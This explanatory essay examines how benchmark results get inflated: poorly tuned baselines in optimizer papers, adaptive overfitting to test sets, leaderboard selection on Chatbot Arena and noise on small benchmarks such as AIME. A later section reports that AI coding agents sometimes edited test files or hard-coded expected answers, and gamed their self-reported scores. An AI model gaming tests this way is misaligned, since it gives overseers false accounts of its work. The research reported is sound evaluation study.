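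They concluded that there were "now enough optimizers" and that research should aim for larger improvements. However, they deliberately left out transformers and other large models, and included only optimizers that use gradients without estimating how the error surface curves. Later work on language models has found optimizers that beat a well-tuned Adam, though by much less than their inventors reported.

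### Optimizers for language models

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) provides the most thorough evidence. It is about pretraining, the expensive stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The usual optimizer for this is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Papers had proposed many replacements, often with claims that they trained models twice as fast.

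Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. They trained the models on one, two, four and eight times the amount of text recommended by the Chinchilla ratio, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. An optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens to reach the loss AdamW reaches with 13 billion has a speedup of 1.3.

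They tuned each method by coordinate descent, starting near the settings its inventors recommended. They varied one hyperparameter across a grid of values while holding the others fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, then moved on to the next hyperparameter, and repeated this until nothing helped. In one example with AdamW, a longer warmup (the period at the start when the learning rate rises) cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch cut it to 3.263. This procedure can miss improvements that require changing two settings at once, but it tunes the baseline in the same way as the methods compared with it.

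A full search for every combination of model and data would have taken too much compute, so they did one for six of the smaller combinations. For six larger ones, they searched only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. AdamW had four such settings. Muon, one of its mathematically more elaborate rivals, had only the learning rate, although it has more settings in total, so counting settings would have wrongly suggested that Muon takes more work to retune. For the 1.2-billion-weight models, they predicted good settings from a formula fitted to the smaller ones.

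A large part of the problem was the poorly tuned baseline. Many earlier papers had used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, following the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million weights. Another optimizer that is twice as fast as untuned AdamW may therefore be no faster than tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues found no speedup above about 1.4 times over tuned AdamW, and the best optimizers' speedup fell to about 1.1 times at the largest model size.

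They also went back to the earlier papers to see what had gone wrong:

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | What Wen and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | AdamW had a learning rate below 0.0006 |
| MARS | 2 | Similar baseline, although the paper's first version showed that AdamW did much better at 0.003 |
| Muon, as tested by the developers of Kimi | 2 | AdamW had a learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009 |
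| SPlus | 2 | The learning rate stayed constant throughout training, which is unusual |
| SOAP | 1.4 | The authors had tuned AdamW separately; the speedup was 1.2 to 1.3 on mid-sized models |

SOAP is the most telling case, because its paper tuned the baseline separately and made the claim that held up best. Sophia's baseline was weak, though not through carelessness. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not shuffle the training text properly, which made higher rates unstable. The rate that suited their software was too low for properly shuffled text. Several later papers used similar baselines. Smerity had described a related habit in *Backing off towards simplicity* (2017), complaining that researchers tune their own models aggressively but copy the baseline's numbers from one paper to the next.

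Comparing two optimizers halfway through training may also rank them in the wrong order. Training normally ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, and the optimizers' loss curves can cross during this period.

Some of the gain was real. On models of up to 520 million weights, Muon, SOAP and two other optimizers that transform whole matrices of gradients were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, even after both sides were carefully tuned. At 1.2 billion weights the advantage is less certain. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, AdamW ended with a loss of 2.752 and Muon with 2.748, a difference barely larger than the 0.003 improvement that Wen and colleagues required before accepting a new setting. The faster optimizers also didn't give better average scores on tests of reading and reasoning at this size. The speedups are also measured in tokens rather than time, and matrix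 methods can take up to 10% longer per step, which would cancel most of a speedup of 1.1.

The tuning at this size was itself uneven, this time in AdamW's favor. With the smallest amount of text, AdamW got a full search of about twenty configurations, while Muon got two configurations and SOAP got one. SOAP's loss there was 2.940, worse than AdamW's 2.905, but SOAP did slightly better than AdamW with every larger amount of text. Its one bad result may be due to poorly predicted settings.

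Wen and colleagues extrapolated their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. The predicted difference was about 0.002, which is smaller than the typical error of either optimizer's formula on the data used to fit it. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate formula of the same kind to each optimizer and found that very different constants fitted the data almost equally well. One constant for AdamW came out at 4,966, give or take 4,612. The decline from 1.4 to 1.1 was measured, but the forecast that AdamW will win at 7 billion is too uncertain to rely on.

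### A careful study with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) also tried to compare optimizers fairly in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained about 2,900 models with eleven optimizers and got a different ranking. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower-fading momentum term to AdamW, did best overall. MARS, which corrects each gradient using the previous one, did about as well as AdEMAMix on their 720-million-weight model. Both beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly ahead of MARS.

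Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor methods such as MARS and AdEMAMix that average out noise. Semenov and colleagues tuned most extensively with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens because their hardware ran efficiently only with large batches.

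This explanation does not fit the results for MARS. In the study by Semenov and colleagues, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. MARS and AdEMAMix were also well ahead on the 720-million-weight model, which was trained with batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies do not conflict on that method.

Their other explanation, learning rates, seems more promising. On models with 520 million weights, the best rates they found were generally between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at their larger scale. In one sweep by Semenov and colleagues, SOAP and an improved version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried. Choi and colleagues checked that their best settings were never at the edge of the search space, because a best setting at the edge suggests that a better one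 may lie outside it. The matrix methods may therefore have had more to gain from a wider search.

Semenov and colleagues show that such choices can reverse a result. SOAP's inventors had adopted several defaults from popular training software, which reduced the learning rate to only 10% of its peak by the end of training, used very little weight decay and added an extra term to the loss. With similar settings, SOAP beat AdamW on a model with 583 million weights. AdamW won when Semenov and colleagues reduced the final learning rate to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the extra term.

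Using the same settings for every optimizer would not have solved this, because the best settings differ between optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient. Both studies did find that MARS beats AdamW, and that weight decay and a low final learning rate are important for every optimizer.

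### What authors say about their tuning

Most authors say they tune their baselines. Varoquaux summarizes a survey of authors at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, with response rates of 35.6% and 48.6%. The vast majority of those who ran experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than fifty training runs. That is a small number, since trying every combination of three values for four hyperparameters takes 81 runs. Most had also tuned their baselines, of which there were typically about four.

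These are authors' own accounts, and those who tuned carelessly may have been less likely to reply. The summary also does not give the number of runs that each baseline received. An author who gives a new method fifty runs and each of four baselines five can truthfully answer yes. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, if all five methods were equally good, the new one would appear 2.2 points better than a typical baseline. It would appear only about 0.8 points better than the best of the four, because four baselines with five runs each amount to twenty tries. Comparing a new method with several baselines therefore gives some protection even when each has had little tuning, if the author reports the gain over the best one.

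## How far selecting on the test set inflates results

Even an author who tunes every method equally can report inflated scores by choosing configurations by their test scores. When earlier test scores guide later choices, the resulting inflation is called adaptive overfitting. The practice breaks a textbook rule, but Fregonara and colleagues give prominent examples. Researchers often lack the official test labels for ImageNet, so they tune on its validation images and report scores on the same images. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, was tuned and scored in much the same way on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

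In theory, this could make a benchmark's scores almost meaningless after several thousand submissions. The damage that researchers have measured is usually much smaller.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher fixes k models before seeing any test scores, then scores each on the same n test examples. Each score differs by chance from the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Hoeffding's inequality says that a single score will be off by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin that covers all k scores at once, with 95% probability:

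ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm. The size of the test set has a much larger effect. With 100 examples, the margin for a thousand models is 23 points. On a benchmark of thirty questions, even a single model has a margin of 25 points.

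### Models chosen in response to scores

The formula no longer applies once the researcher uses earlier scores to choose the next model to submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows why with an attack that requires no skill at the task.

Suppose a competition has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose hidden answers come from coin flips, so no method can truly do better than 50%. A contestant submits 1,000 random answer sheets and sees the score of each. About half score above 50% by luck, and these average about 50.4%. The contestant then fills in a final sheet with the majority answer among these lucky sheets for each question. Each lucky sheet is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question, but a vote among 500 of them adds up these small advantages. The final sheet scores about 57%, though it would score 50% on new questions.

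The inflation of 7 points is three times the 2.3-point margin for a thousand models fixed in advance, although the contestant submitted only 1,001 answer sheets. The final sheet depends on which of the first 1,000 beat 50%. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, each of which could lead to a different final sheet, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. We therefore replace k with 2ᵏ in the formula. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the margin grows like √(k/n), and in this example it rises to about 19 points.

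Blum and Hardt prove that the attack inflates scores by on the order of √(k/n). A contestant who submitted as many random sheets as there are questions would score about 71% with the final sheet. They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 for the public leaderboard. The leaderboard reported scores to five decimal places, following the practice of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The final submission received a strongly inflated score on the leaderboard but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

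Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the margin is one percentage point, a contestant can see at most about a hundred improvements, however many models they submit. This greatly reduces the number of possible sequences of feedback that a guarantee has to cover. For k submissions and a test set of n examples, the worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k. However, contestants get an accurate estimate only of the best score so far and learn little about their failures.

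The Ladder resisted the random-guessing attack well, since each new record makes the next one less likely. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, but that competition had little overfitting to prevent. The Ladder can still leak information, because it releases the exact or nearly exact score of each new best model. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits this leak and proposes replacing the released score with an estimate based on random resampling of the test data.

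### Rebuilding two old test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks to see how much almost a decade of competition among researchers had inflated scores. They went back to the original sources of images and followed the original labeling instructions as closely as they could. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small pictures, and 10,000 for ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. They then tested a wide range of published models on the new images.

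Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. This looks like severe overfitting, but three things could lower a score on a rebuilt test set: overfitting to the old one, chance, and a difference between the two sets of images. Chance could explain only a point or two. To distinguish the other explanations, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, newer models should have lost more of their apparent advantage. In fact their advantage grew:

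| Benchmark | Model | Old test set (%) | New test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest tested) | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 |

Across all the models, each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. For ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new test sets.

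A harder test set can by itself make weaker classifiers lose more accuracy than stronger ones. In a simple model by Recht and colleagues, each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If the images became hard enough to lower the weakest CIFAR-10 classifier from 85.6% to 73.1%, the model predicts that the best would fall from 98.4% to 95.5%, which is exactly the measured score. The slope of 1.7 is therefore no reason to think that newer classifiers are unusually robust, but it also suggests that overfitting grew little, if at all, over the years. For ImageNet, the same calculation starting from AlexNet predicts 73.7% for the best classifier, which actually scored 72.2%. The gap could reflect a little overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

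Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the difficulty of a test set can change. For ImageNet, they asked online workers to pick out the images that belonged to each category. From the same pool of correctly labeled images, they built three test sets that differed in how many workers had picked each image. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one and 2.1 points higher on another. This makes distribution shift the most likely cause of the drop, but they could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's new score by roughly the same amount.

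### Competitions with a second test set

Kaggle competitions avoid the need to rebuild a test set because the organizers usually split the test data at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, while the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. If the split is random, a consistent gap between the two scores suggests adaptive overfitting.

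Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 such competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and looked most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, public and private scores were close across the full set of submissions, and the exception did not have a properly random split. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the differences were slightly larger, but typically a percentage point or less.

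The competitions with larger gaps mostly had small test sets. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Recordings of the same person resemble each other, so that test set was effectively much smaller than 4,000. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

The differences between public and private scores were often larger than chance alone would produce, especially among top submissions, so overfitting can't be ruled out. With a very large test set, though, even a tiny systematic difference is statistically detectable. The later *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

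Deliberately tuning to a public leaderboard can still cause visible overfitting. In a 2014 competition on detecting the Higgs boson, the physicist Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and the resulting peak in that score did not appear on the private data. Losing seven places need not mean a large loss of accuracy, because a small change in score can move a team many places when many contestants are nearly tied.

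### Tuning 36,000 models on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues directly compared results from tuning on the test set with results from tuning on separate data, which neither of the studies above could do. They used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a small artificial dataset called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks. The GLUE tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

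They tested eight models on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs for each of the 40 pairs. In every run they split the data afresh, drew 30 configurations at random and trained the model once with each, for a total of 36,000 trained models. They then picked each run's winner in two ways, by validation score and by test score. The inflation is the difference between the two winners' test scores. Both winners came from the same 30 trained models, so only the selection score differed.

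The table gives the average inflation on each benchmark and, for comparison, the chance error of a single test score. The chance error is calculated from the models' average accuracy, as in the digit example.

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average inflation (points) | Chance error (points) | Rank changes, one model tuned on test data | Rank changes, all models tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
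| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 |

All 40 pairs showed some inflation. It ranged from about half the chance error to about all of it, so it was largest on the smallest test set and barely noticeable on the largest. If the 30 configurations had been equally good and their errors independent, the best test score would have been too high by about twice the chance error. The actual inflation was smaller partly because some configurations were clearly better than others. On CIFAR-10, selecting on validation scores and selecting on test scores gave the same configuration in nearly half of the runs, so those runs had no inflation.

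In 35 of the 40 pairs, the average inflation was smaller than the variation between runs, measured as the standard deviation of the test score after validation tuning. The five exceptions were four models on MRPC and one on RTE, where the inflation reached 1.25 times that variation. The comparison is lenient because each run used a new data split as well as new configurations and seeds. Averaging over repeated runs also reduces random variation but not inflation, which always raises the score.

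The effect on rankings depended on which models were tuned on the test data. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model at a time on the test data and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. On RTE, the second-best model trailed the best by only half a point, and tuning on the test set raised its score by 1.6 points. When they tuned every model on the test data, only two models changed rank, each swapping places with a neighbor less than a third of a point away, and the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Rankings on CIFAR-10 hardly changed even when only one model was tuned on the test data, so CIFAR-10 provides weaker evidence than the other four benchmarks that tuning every model the same way preserves rankings.

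The inflation also disappeared on new data. Fregonara and colleagues tested their chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. Those chosen by validation score averaged 86.16%, and those chosen by test score averaged 86.12%. Selecting on the test set had inflated the reported score without making the chosen model noticeably better or worse.

These results support comparing two published scores if both models were tuned on the test set to a similar degree, but they don't justify comparing such a score with one from a researcher who kept the test set separate. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body, in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test data reached the top ranks.

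Random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, as the paper acknowledges. It draws all 30 configurations without using any scores, so the formula for models fixed in advance still applies. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much results are inflated when researchers study each score before deciding what to try next. Inflation was also small in one extra experiment with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples, but that experiment used random search too.

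### Why the damage is usually small

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old record, they learn little they could exploit from each score. This could help explain the results for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though it depends on how researchers behave in private. It can't explain the result of the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, who always took the highest score and required no minimum improvement.

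Recht and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers try a much narrower range of models than the theory allows for. They found that the standard networks for CIFAR-10 made many of the same mistakes, which makes chance differences between their scores smaller. If two models are each 94% accurate on 10,000 test examples and their mistakes are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points. If exactly one of them is right on only 2% of the examples, the standard error is 0.14 points. The random guesses in Blum and Hardt's attack share mistakes only by chance, which makes them unusually good at exploiting a test set.

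Both explanations were plausible in 2019, and Recht and colleagues said their experiments gave little reason to prefer either. They could both be right, since each describes a limit on how many different final models researchers could arrive at by using test scores.

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper, argues in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because rankings often hold up on new data while scores do not. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its creators made as different from ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

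Hardt doubts that this stability carries over to language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, and outsiders often can't tell how much of it resembles the test. A weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more text that does. This can happen even if nobody tuned the model on its test scores, so the reassuring results about reusing test sets do not apply.

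### AI agents that revise after every score

AI research agents are a harder test of these explanations. An agent can write code, train a model, read the score and change its approach many times without a break. It can change its data as well as its settings, as *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out. Unlike random search, an agent uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, and the theory gives its weakest guarantees for this kind of adaptive choice.

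Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied agents based on the language model Claude Opus working on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, census records and text. An agent proposed models one after another and saw the validation score of each. The researchers kept a further set of data hidden to check the results.

They tested whether the agent's successful strategy was simple enough to fit into a very short message by having another copy of Claude compress it into at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then received this message and the training data, but not the validation data, the original code or the history of scores. A short message cannot describe many quirks of particular validation examples, so if the success had depended on such quirks, the fresh agent should have failed to reproduce it. With 32 tokens, the fresh agents largely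 matched the original performance. In one example, the first agent had made about 30 unusual choices while training a language model. The result held up when the strategy was compressed to 16 tokens, but got much worse at 8, when the message no longer specified details such as the batch size.

This supports the idea that good methods are usually short to describe, at least for a reader who knows the field. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the experimental evidence. Its formula is similar to the earlier one, but k is now the number of possible messages. For 16 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is about 14 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues agree that this bound is loose, since most strings of tokens are not sensible research advice. The fresh agent may already know what works on CIFAR-10 from decades of published research, including years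 of results from reusing its test set.

In another experiment, they used a version of the Ladder that gave the agent only one bit of feedback, whether each model had beaten the best so far. This worked as well as full scores or better, which suggests that the agents didn't need the detailed information that makes overfitting possible. It also allows a much tighter guarantee. Suppose an agent may submit 50 models, stops after seven improvements and has 5,000 validation examples. The first model necessarily counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions. Even with that many possibilities, the margin for the final model is only 4.7 points.

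In the experiments above, Bertran and colleagues withheld the validation examples from the agents and told them to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide. When they instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, the agents overfitted heavily. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent had to reproduce them from a short message. Used as a test for cheating, this reproduction step flagged every checkpoint that exploited the validation data and 9% of those that did not.

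Agents sometimes cheat without such an instruction. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, that gives agents programming problems in an environment where they can write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated in some cases. This produces a false score more directly than adaptive overfitting does, because the agent gets the answers themselves and doesn't have to infer anything from a series of scores.

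Estimates of how much agents overfit in ordinary use are harder to interpret. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions in which agents can earn medals. Choosing an agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to repeated use of the validation data. But picking the best test score also captures lucky results, so some of the gap would appear even if the agents had not overfitted. *FML-bench* (2026) defines both a signed and an absolute gap between agents' improvements on validation and test data, but its results table uses the absolute one. A large figure could therefore mean either an inflated validation score or an easier test set.

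The same problem arises when developers tune an existing language model. In simulations and in experiments on the question-answering benchmark MMLU-Pro, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the winner's own score can be too optimistic, and that reporting it can change which system a user would deploy.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A developer can benefit from selection without tuning anything, by submitting several versions of a model to a leaderboard and publishing only the one with the highest score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies did this on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known ranking of language models. Users of the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating.

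Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

To measure the effect of chance alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models fell between them on the leaderboard. The difference was well within the margins of error of about 20 points either way. With margins that wide, picking the best of 27 identical copies would inflate its rating by about 21 points on average. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which did well in internal tests. These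 scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The second gap may include a real difference in what voters prefer. A company that tests 27 versions will therefore probably find one that is better on the Arena, as well as one that was lucky. The paper's simulations also show an advantage from testing more variants, but it reports the size of that advantage inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

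Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of their models less often than its rivals. Their criticism of the site's policies deserves some caution because they have an interest in the outcome, but the effect of picking the best of many noisy scores follows from simple probability.

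Private testing also gave companies more of the site's questions, which they could use as training data. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model did get better at such questions, but it improved little on other tasks, so the higher win rate was not a sign of general ability.

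If every developer tested the same number of variants, much of the inflation from luck would cancel out, as it did when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set. On the Arena, one company privately tested 27 variants, while most tested one or none. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the site publish every variant's score and limit how many each developer can test at once, for example to three.

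## Small benchmarks and lucky runs

The same configuration scores differently from run to run, so a researcher can report a misleading score even without tuning anything or using the test set to make a choice. Publishing the best score from ten runs overstates how well the method usually performs, and a single run may also have been lucky without the researcher knowing it.

### Three sources of variation

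Chance affects a language model's score in three ways. Some training seeds produce better models than others. The trained model also generates each token of its answer partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Finally, the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included, and the model might have scored better on a different set.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for a trained model that answers each of n questions K times:

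variance of the average score = (Q + S/K) / n

Q measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and S is the average variance of a single answer to a given question. Asking each question more times shrinks only the part due to S, while adding questions shrinks both parts.

The formula describes a single trained model, so it leaves out the training seed. An unlucky seed can make a model worse at many questions, and averaging over more answers or more questions won't remove that effect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, more of these pairs differed significantly than the other two kinds of chance would explain. On HellaSwag, where models pick the most sensible ending to a passage, fewer did.

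| Source of variation | Testing the same model again | Retraining with new seeds | Adding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices while answering | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Training seed | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks only in part |
| Which questions the benchmark contains | No change | No change | Shrinks |

### What thirty questions can show

Researchers often test mathematical reasoning on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. One year's contest has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model gets 30% of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8.4 points. This error comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. If the model solved the same nine questions every time, all of the error would come from the choice of questions,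 and rerunning the test would not reduce it.

Most models are less consistent than that. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran a small reasoning model ten times on the 2024 AIME. The model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The total standard error of one run at that accuracy is 8.3 points. Since variances add, the choice of questions must contribute a standard error of about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the part due to random answers from 4.8 points to 1.5, but the total falls only from 8.3 to 6.9.

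Publishing the best of those ten runs would add about 7.4 points on average, so a 28.7% model would appear to score 36%. Reporting the average instead still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *STEPS* (2026), one model scored 77.1% on the 2024 AIME, with a 95% interval from 62.7% to 89.4%. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the same model's interval was only 96.0% to 98.5%, partly because scores close to 100% vary less.

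Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than these intervals suggest because language models, like the image classifiers, tend to make the same mistakes. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang finds that once results are paired, randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so rerunning a test improves the precision of a comparison more than that of a single score.

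Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one answer per question, the difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as one model's score. On the AIME at 30% accuracy, a new method would have to gain about 16 points, or five questions, to be convincing. This threshold is approximate because the usual significance formulas work best with more than 100 questions.

### A retest of reasoning models

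The model in the AIME example was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights. DeepSeek made it by training a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on solutions written by its own much larger R1 model. In early 2025, several groups trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers, and reported higher scores. Research groups in this area tested their models very differently. Some averaged 64 runs and others ran the test once, and the limit on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

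Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much such choices matter, using six models with 1.5 billion weights and three with 7 billion. They ran each model 20 times on the 30-question 2024 AIME, the 40-question AMC 2023 contest and MATH-500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because chance variation on 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation much above 9 points, and none in their main results exceeds that.

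The sampling settings also changed the scores. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens, and varying it from 0 to 1 changed a model's average by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, changed the average by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. A low limit on answer length cut off some answers, which reduced accuracy.

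Even the hardware seemed to affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's score on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 8 points. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, which may change one token and then everything the model writes after it. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of five ten-run averages, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference. They also compared two testing programs. One model scored 26.6% on both. Another scored 22.2% on one and 17.7% on the other, but each score came from three runs, so the gap could still be chance.

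They then retested published models on one type of machine, with the best sampling settings for each. They used ten runs for the AIME and AMC and three for the larger benchmarks. These are some of the results for models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
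| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

Open-RS1 scored about the same as the starting model, although the developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15%. Hochlehnert and colleagues state that all the improvements on the 2024 AIME fall within the range of the starting model's own runs, but elsewhere they make an exception for DeepScaleR. Their comparison is harsh because it sets averages of ten runs against the spread of single runs. The starting model's average has a standard error of only 1.5 points. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is 3.2 times the standard error of the difference, and FastCuRL's lead of 7.6 points is 3.7 times. Random variation between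 runs is therefore unlikely to explain either gain.

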